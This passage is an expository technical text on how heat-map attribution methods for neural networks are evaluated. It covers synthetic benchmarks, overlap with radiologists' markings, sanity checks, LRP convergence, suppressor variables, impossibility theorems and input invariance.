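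The researchers measure each part's effect as the fall in the score when that part is removed. They then add up a heat map's values over each part and check whether these totals rank the parts in the same order as their effects. They also test, for example, whether a map ignores background objects that don't affect the score. The 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods they tested had different strengths and weaknesses.

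FunnyBirds solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but its images are less realistic. A program can remove a rendered beak because it is a clearly bounded object, but it can't cut out the texture of a photograph or the noise in an X-ray, which have no outline. The test also can't show whether a map is right about what matters within a part.

Another kind of synthetic benchmark uses formulas instead of pictures. Caicedo and colleagues trained networks on functions with known components and scored how well each method recovered those components. Their method scored 0.989, compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP and 0.922 for integrated gradients. The comparison favours their method because it is designed to recover a whole curve for each feature, whereas the other two assign one number per feature and input.

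### Making removal part of training

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the objection about unfamiliar inputs into the definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a family of interventions, such as replacing words with a blank, and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires that the attributions predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within the tolerance:

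|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

Here Δ is the change in the output score that the intervention causes, and Δ̂ is the change that the attributions imply. The second condition, validity, requires that training included inputs altered in this way or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Unlike the deletion test, agreement depends on the size of the attributions. In the example network at (1, 2), integrated gradients give (3, 1), which predicts that setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, but it lowers it by only 2. Occlusion gives (2, 1), which is correct for each input alone but predicts a drop of 3 when both are removed, and the actual drop is 4. No pair of numbers fits all three removals, and the best choice, (7/3, 4/3), is off by ⅓ on each. An attribution can therefore be faithful for one family of interventions but not for a larger one, and for some families no attribution meets a strict tolerance.

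Validity is the more controversial condition. An ordinary image classifier was not trained on images with holes, so no attribution meant to show the effect of a hole can be faithful to the classifier, however well the attribution predicts the score. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which built the language model Steerling-8B to meet their definition. In training, the model reconstructs text in which a random share of the words, from none to all, is hidden, so it has learned what a blank means. Retraining in ROAR has a similar purpose but produces networks that nobody will use, whereas Steerling is itself the model that people would want explained.

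The company stands to benefit from a standard that most other models fail, but the argument doesn't depend on this. If a network wasn't trained on texts with blanks, its score for such a text may be a poor measure of what the missing word contributed. But the network still computes that score, and a prediction of it can be right or wrong. A developer who wants to know how a classifier will behave under a new lamp or at a new hospital is asking about the kind of input that a validity requirement excludes.

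The first condition is also easier to meet than it may seem. Madsen and colleagues compute a word's attribution by blanking the word and measuring the change in the score. Removing one word at a time therefore gives perfect agreement by construction, and only removing several words together tests the attributions.

### Overlap with expert markings

Medical studies often compare heat maps with regions that experts have marked. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the expert's region and the map's bright region, divided by the total area the two cover together. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or one third. A simpler measure, the pointing game, checks whether the brightest point of the map lies inside the expert's region.

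*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) classes such measures as tests of plausibility. As with the boxes in the comparison of LRP composites, the marking is the same for every network, so a faithful map of a network that recognised the hospital by a metal marker would not overlap with the marking.

Even methods that look accurate can have low plausibility. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applied the pointing game to 520 findings in chest X-rays. The brightest point of a Grad-CAM map was inside the marked region for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 38.1% with a vision transformer. The point that radiologists marked as most representative was inside the region in 88.8% of cases. A 2022 study, described in Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*,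 compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on ten conditions and concluded that the methods were not yet ready for clinical use.

The share of hits doesn't show why the maps miss. On a larger set of findings from the same hospital, the transformer's maps hit the marked region 36.8% of the time overall, but only 15.1% of the time for findings that the classifier had flagged. The maps may misrepresent how the transformer decided, or the transformer may have recognised these findings from something outside the marked region.

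High overlap can be just as misleading. In 2026, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited four models that combine images and text by comparing their heat maps with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays. According to a Russian press report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*, the maps did no better on typical cases than templates that show where a disease occurs on average. An enlarged heart, for example, is in much the same place in every patient, so a map can mark it correctly without using the image. Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, located the disease better than the templates, but only in atypical cases.

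A heat map that doesn't highlight the disease may still be faithful to the model, because some models barely use the image. In *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), MedGemma's attention covered the marked regions less than it covered random regions elsewhere. LLaVA-RAD placed only 1.2% of its attention in the marked regions, and it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that the two qualities can diverge. It compared class activation maps, which include Grad-CAM, with maps from a method called PACE. When a loose overlap was enough, PACE agreed better with the radiologists, but it agreed less with the classifier on all three types of network. The paper recommends PACE for locating the disease and class activation maps for explaining the network's prediction.

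Overlap is also only a rough measure of plausibility. In the Hyderabad audit, MAIRA-2's maps had the higher overlap, but the two radiologists who reviewed the maps rated MedGemma's higher (*What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*, The New Indian Express). The researchers suggest that a broader map can be more useful because radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), physicians' ratings of heat maps correlated only 0.26 with overlap (IoU), and the physicians hardly agreed with one another.

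## Does a heat map depend on what the network has learned?

A heat map can explain a network's decision only if a network that decides differently would get a different map. The output of an edge detector, which traces sharp changes of brightness in a photograph without using a network, can look much like a heat map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that destroy what a network has learned and check whether its heat maps change. Guided backpropagation did badly on them, and later work found the same weakness in several LRP rules. Researchers still disagree about how much these results count against a method.

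### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, until none of the trained weights are left. The map after each step is compared with the original map. Adebayo and colleagues ran it on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and on small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

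The second test trains a new network on the same images with their labels shuffled. This network can only memorise the labels. In the experiments it reached over 95% accuracy on the training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps can't reflect any relationship between images and labels.

The researchers used four measures of similarity between two maps. The first two were rank correlations of the pixels' scores, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the maps, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges.

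Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. With random weights, guided backpropagation's maps reportedly didn't change at all, and neither did those of guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies them by a Grad-CAM map. For one network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of the same network with random weights. Shuffling the labels did change guided backpropagation's maps, but the maps still marked most of a digit as positive evidence.

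The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. After several blocks of Inception v3 had received random weights, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the absolute values still correlated with those of the original map. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. The outline comes from multiplying by the input, which leaves a background of zeros blank whatever the weights are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map. They add that the conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

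Two details weaken the original results. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the trained network's maps as guided backpropagation's did, although the original paper counts Grad-CAM as passing. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) also reports a bug in the original code that kept guided backpropagation's maps identical when the early layers were randomized. In that paper's own experiments, the maps still stayed the same when only the last layer was randomized.

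### How guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

In 2018, Weili Nie, Yang Zhang and Ankit Patel offered an explanation by showing that, under certain conditions, guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, even in a network with random weights. A filter in the first layer is active when the weighted sum of the pixels beneath it is positive, so active filters tend to resemble the patch of the image they cover. The backward pass adds up the weights of the active filters, each multiplied by the derivative that reaches it. In a random network, about half these derivatives are negative, so in an ordinary gradient the resemblance cancels out and leaves something close to noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative derivatives, so the resemblance remains.

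Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (2, 0), and the first layer has many filters of four kinds, with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two kinds are active. If both receive the same positive amount on average, the result is proportional to (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch itself. The layers above affect the brightness of this copy but have little effect on its pattern.

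### Why positive shares converge

LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 has a related problem. This rule divides relevance in proportion to the positive contributions only, so each layer's step is a matrix of non-negative shares, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as the number of matrices grows. The columns of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of one another, so it turns every starting vector into the same pattern, differing only in scale and sign.

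For example, suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other one. The matrix has 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 off it. Explaining the first class means starting with a relevance of (1, 0), and explaining the second means starting with (0, 1):

| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
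| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| 2 | (5/9, 4/9) | (4/9, 5/9) |
| 3 | (14/27, 13/27) | (13/27, 14/27) |
| limit | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The difference between the two classes shrinks to a third with each layer, so after 15 layers it is less than a ten-millionth of its original size. The relevance still adds up to 1 in every layer, so conservation does not prevent this shrinkage.

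The theorem requires layers that mix relevance between neurons. If each neuron passed all its relevance to the one directly below it, (1, 0) would remain (1, 0). Convolutional filters that cover only one position of the image mix the channels at that position but don't move relevance to other positions. The convergence then happens separately at each position, so the map can still show that one region matters more than another.

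Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, without changing the network. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. With the α = 1, β = 0 rule, VGG-16's maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. The theorem explains why Gibaru and Nyiri found that this rule's maps hardly change with the class.

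*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) traces the insensitivity of guided backpropagation and LRP to an alignment between their attributions and the input image. This broader explanation doesn't require non-negative matrices, so it covers both methods.

### Which LRP rules this affects

Sixt and colleagues also started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and measured how closely the results pointed in the same direction. Together with the sanity checks, this gives the following picture:

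| LRP rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | doesn't converge |
| α = 1, β = 0 | converges, among the fastest of all methods tested |
| α = 2, β = 1 | converges, despite passing on negative relevance |
| α = 5, β = 4 | converges considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| Basic rule in the top layers, alpha-beta rule below | on VGG-16, later layers change the brightness of regions but not their details; on ResNet-50, the whole map converges |

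The basic rule avoids this problem because it is equivalent to gradient times input. The epsilon rule also avoids it when ε is small. The study did not include the gamma rule, but that rule approaches α = 1, β = 0 as γ grows, so a large γ should cause the same problem.

Negative shares can keep the maps of two classes apart. With 2 on the diagonal and −1 off it, the shares still add up to one, but (1, 0) becomes (2, −1), (5, −4) and (14, −13), while (0, 1) ends up at (−13, 14). The two maps have opposite signs. Avoiding convergence this way also produces large values that nearly cancel, and Sixt and colleagues got rather noisy maps with large α and β. DeepLIFT, the other propagation method that passed, lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When the researchers separated the two, it converged as well.

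For an audit, the convergence matters most when two networks share their early layers. Suppose the fruit packer trains two classifiers on the same foundation model, one relying on the bruise and the other on the shadow. A fully converged rule would produce the same map for both. The usual composites reduce this risk because the basic rule near the output can still determine which region of the photograph gets the relevance.

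*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposes a different remedy: comparing the chosen class's map with those of all other classes and setting irrelevant pixels to zero. With this change, both LRP and gradient times input passed the sanity checks. But Sixt and colleagues found that a similar method, which subtracts the map of the other classes, does not resolve the underlying convergence.

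### Tasks that change the outcome

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome depends on the task as well as on the attribution method. An MNIST image contains nothing except a digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond to it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. Two similar maps then don't prove that the method ignores the network. In causal terms, the task confounds the comparison, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the change in the map over several tasks t:

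Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S(x; M) is the heat map of image x for model M, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, and M′ has random weights.

They then designed tasks in which a network must ignore part of the image. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, and trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. They also placed pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from the same five classes, which included espresso but not baboon, and ResNet-18 was about 77% accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed the test on every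 task.

These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but not the narrower claim that it ignores the later layers. Training on the pairs may have left the early layers barely responding to baboons, and guided backpropagation can show that through the activations. Because a baboon was never the correct answer, the experiment also can't show whether the map changes when a user asks about a different class in the same picture.

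### What randomising from the top leaves intact

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compare two kinds of test that gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did worse than gradient methods in sanity checks that randomize the network's weights, but clearly better in a deletion test that blurred patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The researchers, who include several of LRP's inventors, blame the sanity checks for this conflict and give two reasons.

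The first is that the similarity measures favour noise. SSIM multiplies two factors, one of which depends on how far the scores in two windows A and B vary together:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, and C is a small constant. The factor is 1 for identical windows and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A method that draws random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Adebayo and colleagues' calibration confirms this, since the average SSIM between a gradient map and random noise was 0.0003. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so low similarity doesn't show that they respond to the weights in a useful way.

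The second reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the forward pass intact. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one activation is ten times as large as another and both get random weights from the same normal distribution. When the larger one contributes positively, the smaller one contributes more only about 3% of the time. In networks like ResNet, skip connections also copy activations past a layer. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34 and found that the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed, as a faithful map should when the output barely changes.

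These arguments show that a faithful map need not change completely, and that a larger change isn't always better. They don't explain the nearly identical maps for different classes, because that comparison uses no random weights and leaves the forward pass unchanged. Random weights also reverse the sign of a strong activation's contribution about half the time, which a signed map should show. Binder and colleagues keep the sanity check as a yes-or-no test of whether a map responds to the weights at all, and reject it only as a way of ranking methods that pass.

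### Repaired tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repaired versions of the random-weight test, also called the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, and randomises the network from the input upwards. As expected, gradient methods lost some of their advantage. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, which suggests that the noise that averaging reduces explains little of the gap.

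Efficient MPRT abandons the comparison of two maps. It computes the entropy ξ of the scores in each map, a measure of how widely they are spread over different values, and checks how much it rises when all the weights become random:

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

Suppose 10 of 100 pixels have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, which gives an entropy of 0.325. If half the pixels have a score of 1 after randomisation, the entropy is 0.693 and the test score is 1.13. However, the measure can't detect a change in the pixels' positions. If the random network's map has ten bright pixels in different places, the entropy stays the same and the test score is zero.

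Under Efficient MPRT, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was consistently best. In some settings a random map ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the epsilon rule, though by small margins. Hedström and colleagues also checked the tests by measuring whether the tests' results stayed stable under slight disturbances and reacted to severe ones. At least one of the two repaired tests scored higher than the original in all 16 comparisons, though often within the margin of error. Each repaired test also scored lower than the original in 4 of the comparisons. None scored above 0.74, where 1 is a perfect score.

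### What passing or failing means

The heat maps changed to some degree for every method that Hedström and colleagues tested, including guided backpropagation and LRP with α = 1, β = 0. The original conclusion that some methods are independent of the model is therefore too strong. A proof, direct measurements and comparisons between classes provide much better evidence that some methods largely ignore the later layers. A map that stays the same for every class can show what the early layers respond to, but not why the network chose "cat" over "dog". Sixt and colleagues concede that such a map may be enough for some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local details are predictive and there is little conflicting evidence.

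Passing the test is weaker evidence, because random noise passes too. Researchers still use the original test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a vision transformer from the top, finds that the maps change, and infers that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't establish that, because a map can depend on every weight and still highlight the wrong region. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) runs the test in both directions. Its maps lose their structure as soon as one layer is randomised, whether the test starts at the top or the bottom, so the result doesn't depend on the disputed order.

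Newer studies also add comparisons that the original test lacked. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) evaluated attribution methods on satellite and aerial images, combining Efficient MPRT with a comparison of maps for different classes. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomised all the weights of a weather and climate model at once, with five different sets of random weights. It compared the trained model's maps with those of the random models, the random models' maps with one another, and all the maps with the input. The maps' spatial patterns had almost nothing in common with the input, but the total attribution of each variable, such as temperature, partly followed the size of its input values.

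## What can a correctly computed heat map still not show?

A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a heat map even when the map responds to every weight in the network and contains no errors. The map may highlight a feature that has no connection with the label, or not show how the score would change if the feature changed. A heat map also can't show some of a network's strategies, because they involve combinations of features or properties of the whole image.

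### Features that help without predicting anything

Suppose the lamp in the packing plant varies in brightness, and the variation is unrelated to whether an apple is bruised. A dark patch could then be a bruise or the effect of dim light. A good network compares the apple with the white tray underneath, because the tray's brightness depends only on the lamp. The tray improves the predictions, although nobody could predict a bruise from the tray alone. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

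*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model of two inputs. A signal s determines the label, and d is independent noise. The inputs are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, so the best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise and leaves s. Suppose s and d are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The model is always right, while someone who sees only x₁ can get the label right 75% of the time, and someone who sees only x₂ can do no better than guess.

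When s = 1 and d = −1, the inputs are 0 and −1 and the score is 1. The methods give these results:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| LRP's basic rule, integrated gradients, interventional Shapley values | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | ½ | ½ |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the input that is unrelated to the label gets all the credit, so looking only at the highest-ranked features doesn't solve the problem. The last row shows Pattern, a correction that Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014. It measures how each input varies with the model's output across the whole dataset, so it gives the same result for every data point. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version of the example and found that the methods that give x₂ zero all use statistics of the training data. Using the data isn't enough,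 because conditional Shapley values also use it and still give x₂ credit.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a feature should get a nonzero attribution only if it has a statistical association with the label. They say that people who use heat maps to find faults in a model or causes of a disease already assume this. In the apple example, the bright tray looks much like the bright corner on the heat map of the network that relied on the shadow. But only the shadow, a confounder, is associated with the label. A developer who mistook the tray for a shortcut and cropped it out would make the network worse.

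A deletion test would not reveal the mistake, because setting x₂ to zero lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 75%, which confirms that x₂ is important. Haufe and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex. The model may be discriminating, or it may be using sex to remove its influence from another feature.

Defenders of the maps can answer that the model does use x₂. If the packer replaced the white tray with a grey one, the network would misestimate the light and might misclassify apples. A map that left the tray blank would not show this weakness. A change in the lamp, by contrast, affects the apple and the tray together and cancels out. Haufe and colleagues say that intervening on the suppressor in an example of this kind would not change the model's output, which is true for the lamp but not for the tray alone.

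The critics show that a feature with a high attribution may have no association with the label, and the defenders show that such a feature may still affect the output. A developer needs the data as well as the heat map to tell a suppressor from a confounder. For example, G-AUDIT's utility measure would be zero for the tray's brightness, a suppressor, and high for the shadow, a confounder.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, make a similar distinction for Shapley values and argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set the highest-ranked ones to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked features by interventional values than by conditional values, which also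 credit features the model doesn't use.

A second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional values found more of the 40 than interventional values did when the model used only a few genes, but interventional values did about as well when the model spread its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional values took six hours. Neither experiment concerned suppressors, and the table above shows that conditional values don't remove them.

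Researchers who study the data rather than the model have reason to use the critics' correction. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, applied it to models that predict behaviour from connections between brain regions. The aim was to find which connections are related to the behaviour, and a connection could have a large raw weight only because it helps cancel noise.

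Critics have built image benchmarks in which a network must recognise simple block shapes in noise. *EXACT* (2024) explains that smoothing the noise turns pixels outside the shape into suppressors, because their noise is then correlated with the noise on the shape. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), attribution methods failed to highlight the shapes consistently and sometimes did worse than edge detectors that ignore the model. But these benchmarks count only the shape's pixels as correct, so a faithful map gets a low score if the network uses the surrounding pixels to remove noise.

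### What attributions can't reveal about a model's behaviour

Suppressors can mislead people about the data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that attributions can also be uninformative about the model. It considers how the output changes when one feature varies within a certain range around its current value. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would improve the model's decision, and a developer may ask whether changing a watermark would affect a diagnosis.

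The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Completeness has the same meaning as before. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The model itself need not be linear. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question. A black image usually does.
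- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as ReLU networks are.

Suppose a user must decide from the attribution alone whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Always answering "rises" is right for every rising model and wrong for every falling one, so the guaranteed success rates for the two kinds of model are 1 and 0. Tossing a coin makes both rates ½. By the theorem, no rule based on the attribution can guarantee two rates that add up to more than 1. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as changing and staying constant.

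The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Let its value be 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose the user wants to know how the model behaves between 0.9 and 1.1. By completeness, the attribution must be f(1) − f(0). Four models could be:

| Model | Between 0.9 and 1.1 | f(1) | f(0) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rises with slope 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | falls with slope −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
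| C | stays at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | rises with slope 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Models A, B and C have the same attribution but behave differently near the input, while model D behaves identically to A there but has a different attribution. For any behaviour near the input, one can produce any attribution by choosing the function's values between that region and the baseline. With more features, the proof uses models that depend on only one of them, so linearity reduces the problem to this one-feature case.

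SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the two axioms named in the theorem. The theorem limits what a user can infer from their results, but Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements at once.

The guarantee must hold for every model in the class, including ones that training would rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For simple models of the form axⁿ − x with a random a, they prove that under certain conditions the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in at least a quarter of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections, and tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They usually changed the feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated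 gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

The image results are less relevant to an audit than they seem, because the researchers changed single pixels, sampling ten for each test, whereas a developer usually wants to know about a region such as a watermark. The attributions might be more useful for larger changes.

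The theorem also doesn't automatically apply to LRP. In a network with biases, the basic rule can equal gradient times input, which gives 1 for model A and −1 for model B. Gradient times input can distinguish the two models because it depends on the local slope and doesn't satisfy completeness. Other LRP rules depend on how the network is built, so the theorem's definition of linearity may not fit them.

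Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether it responds to a feature, a program can try n random values and check whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount ε. This never gives a false alarm. If the feature can vary by δ and the output changes by at most L per unit, the probability of detecting a real response is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

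With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect a response at least 92% of the time. For ten features that vary independently, reaching 90% takes about 20,000 queries, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. This approach is therefore impractical for a whole watermark, which has far more than ten pixels. Testing the network with the watermark removed takes only one query per photograph, but it addresses a narrower question.

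The theorem does not apply to some questions. The gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a small enough change in the input. For a linear model, SHAP and integrated gradients show how the model behaves once the user accounts for the distance from the baseline. In the example with one feature, the attribution also correctly gives how much higher the score is than at the baseline, but using that difference to predict the effect of a smaller change is a mistake.

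### Features that matter only together

Direct queries are also useful when a model responds to a combination. Suppose the packer's network looks for a dark spot and a shadow, and each is either present or absent. Three possible networks give the same score when both are present:

| Network | Both | Only one | Neither | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ and ½ |
| adds them up | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ and ½ |
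| needs either | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ and ½ |

The developer would get the same map from all three networks, although removing the shadow would lower the score to 0 in the first, lower it to ½ in the second and leave it unchanged in the third. Occlusion distinguishes them, giving values of 1 and 1 for the first network, ½ and ½ for the second, and 0 and 0 for the third. But the first network's values add up to 2 when its score is 1, so occlusion values can't serve as shares of the score.

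No other way of dividing the credit solves the problem in general. Two features have four combinations, and d features have 2^d, while the map has only one number for each feature. To find an interaction between the spot and the shadow, the developer can test the four combinations and calculate

f(both) − f(spot only) − f(shadow only) + f(neither)

This gives 1, 0 and −1 for the three networks. Some methods score pairs of features, as BiLRP does for pairs of images. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so someone must choose which pairs to look at or group the pixels first. Pairwise scores also miss interactions among three or more features.

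Interactions between inputs are also a problem for the critics' criterion. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025), the label depends on whether two signals s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the best model uses the product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). None of the three inputs predicts the label by itself, because either sign of one signal is equally compatible with both labels. If only inputs that are individually associated with the label may get credit, none of the three can. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that combinations of variables can contain information that no single variable contains.

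Gjølbye and colleagues want x₁ and x₂ to get credit and x₃ to get none. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around one input, as LIME does, and then measures how each feature varies with that model's output across training examples similar to the input. They report that PatternLocal gave x₃ almost no credit, while LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient gave it a substantial amount. However, their proof that x₃ gets exactly zero uses correlations from the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, and the result becomes proportional to the gradient again. So the method needs a neighbourhood large enough to contain the correlations but small enough for a linear model to fit.

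### Properties of the whole image

A heat map divides a network's score among locations in the image, so it can't show that the network relies on a property with no particular location, such as brightness or blur. Suppose a network's score is the average brightness of four pixels in a row. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the score is ½ and the pixels contribute ¼, 0, ¼ and 0. The map looks like the stripes in the picture, so a reader might conclude that the network detects stripes. For (0, 1, 0, 1), the score is the same but the map is reversed. The gradient is ¼ for every pixel in both cases, so a gradient map is uniform, and many readers would think the explanation had failed.

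Blur is even harder to show, because it consists of missing detail. Suppose a blur detector starts with a score of 3 and subtracts the difference in brightness between each pair of neighbouring pixels. The sharp stripes (1, 0, 1, 0) have three differences of 1, so they score 0. A completely blurred version, with ½ everywhere, scores 3. That score comes entirely from the constant in the formula, which is the bias, so LRP's basic rule can assign all of it to the bias and produce a blank map.

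Pixel maps have this limit, but other ways of describing the image can avoid it. When Kauffmann and colleagues audited the anomaly detectors, they attributed the score to frequencies and found that noise mattered. Concept methods can also help, because a channel can respond to blur even though blur has no location. But someone has to choose suitable frequencies or recognise what the channel's examples have in common. A developer can also blur or brighten the photographs and record the score, but this too requires suspecting the property first. Researchers have planted blur as a shortcut to test whether heat maps help people notice it.

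### The same prediction with a different map

A heat map can also change even though the network makes its decision in the same way. Developers often shift pixel values before training, for example by subtracting the average. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) studied networks whose first layer exactly cancels such a shift. Adding a constant m to the input changes a neuron's weighted sum by w·m, and subtracting w·m from its bias restores the original sum. The weights, predictions and gradients stay the same.

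For example, suppose the score is 3x₁ + x₂, and a digit has a stroke at the first pixel and background at the second, coded as (1, 0). The score is 3, and the contributions are 3 and 0. If the developer codes the pixels from −1 to 0 instead, the same picture becomes (0, −1). With a bias of 4 to correct for the shift, the score is still 0 − 1 + 4 = 3. But the contributions are now 0 and −1, so the stroke appears to contribute nothing and the background counts as evidence against the class.

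Kindermans and colleagues tested this with a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy under both codings. Switching the coding changed the maps from gradient times input, LRP's basic rule and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. It didn't change the maps from the gradient or guided backpropagation. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gave the same maps, because the value for black shifted along with the digit. SmoothGrad averages the maps of another method, and its maps changed if that method's did.

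"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" proposes input invariance as a requirement: if a transformation of the input doesn't affect the model's predictions, it shouldn't affect the map either. But a zero baseline can mean black in one pixel coding and white in another, so the two maps arguably compare the image with different baselines. If the codings differ only by a uniform shift, using the same color as the baseline in both keeps the map unchanged. LRP's pixel rule also handles this case, because the lowest and highest pixel values it uses shift too.

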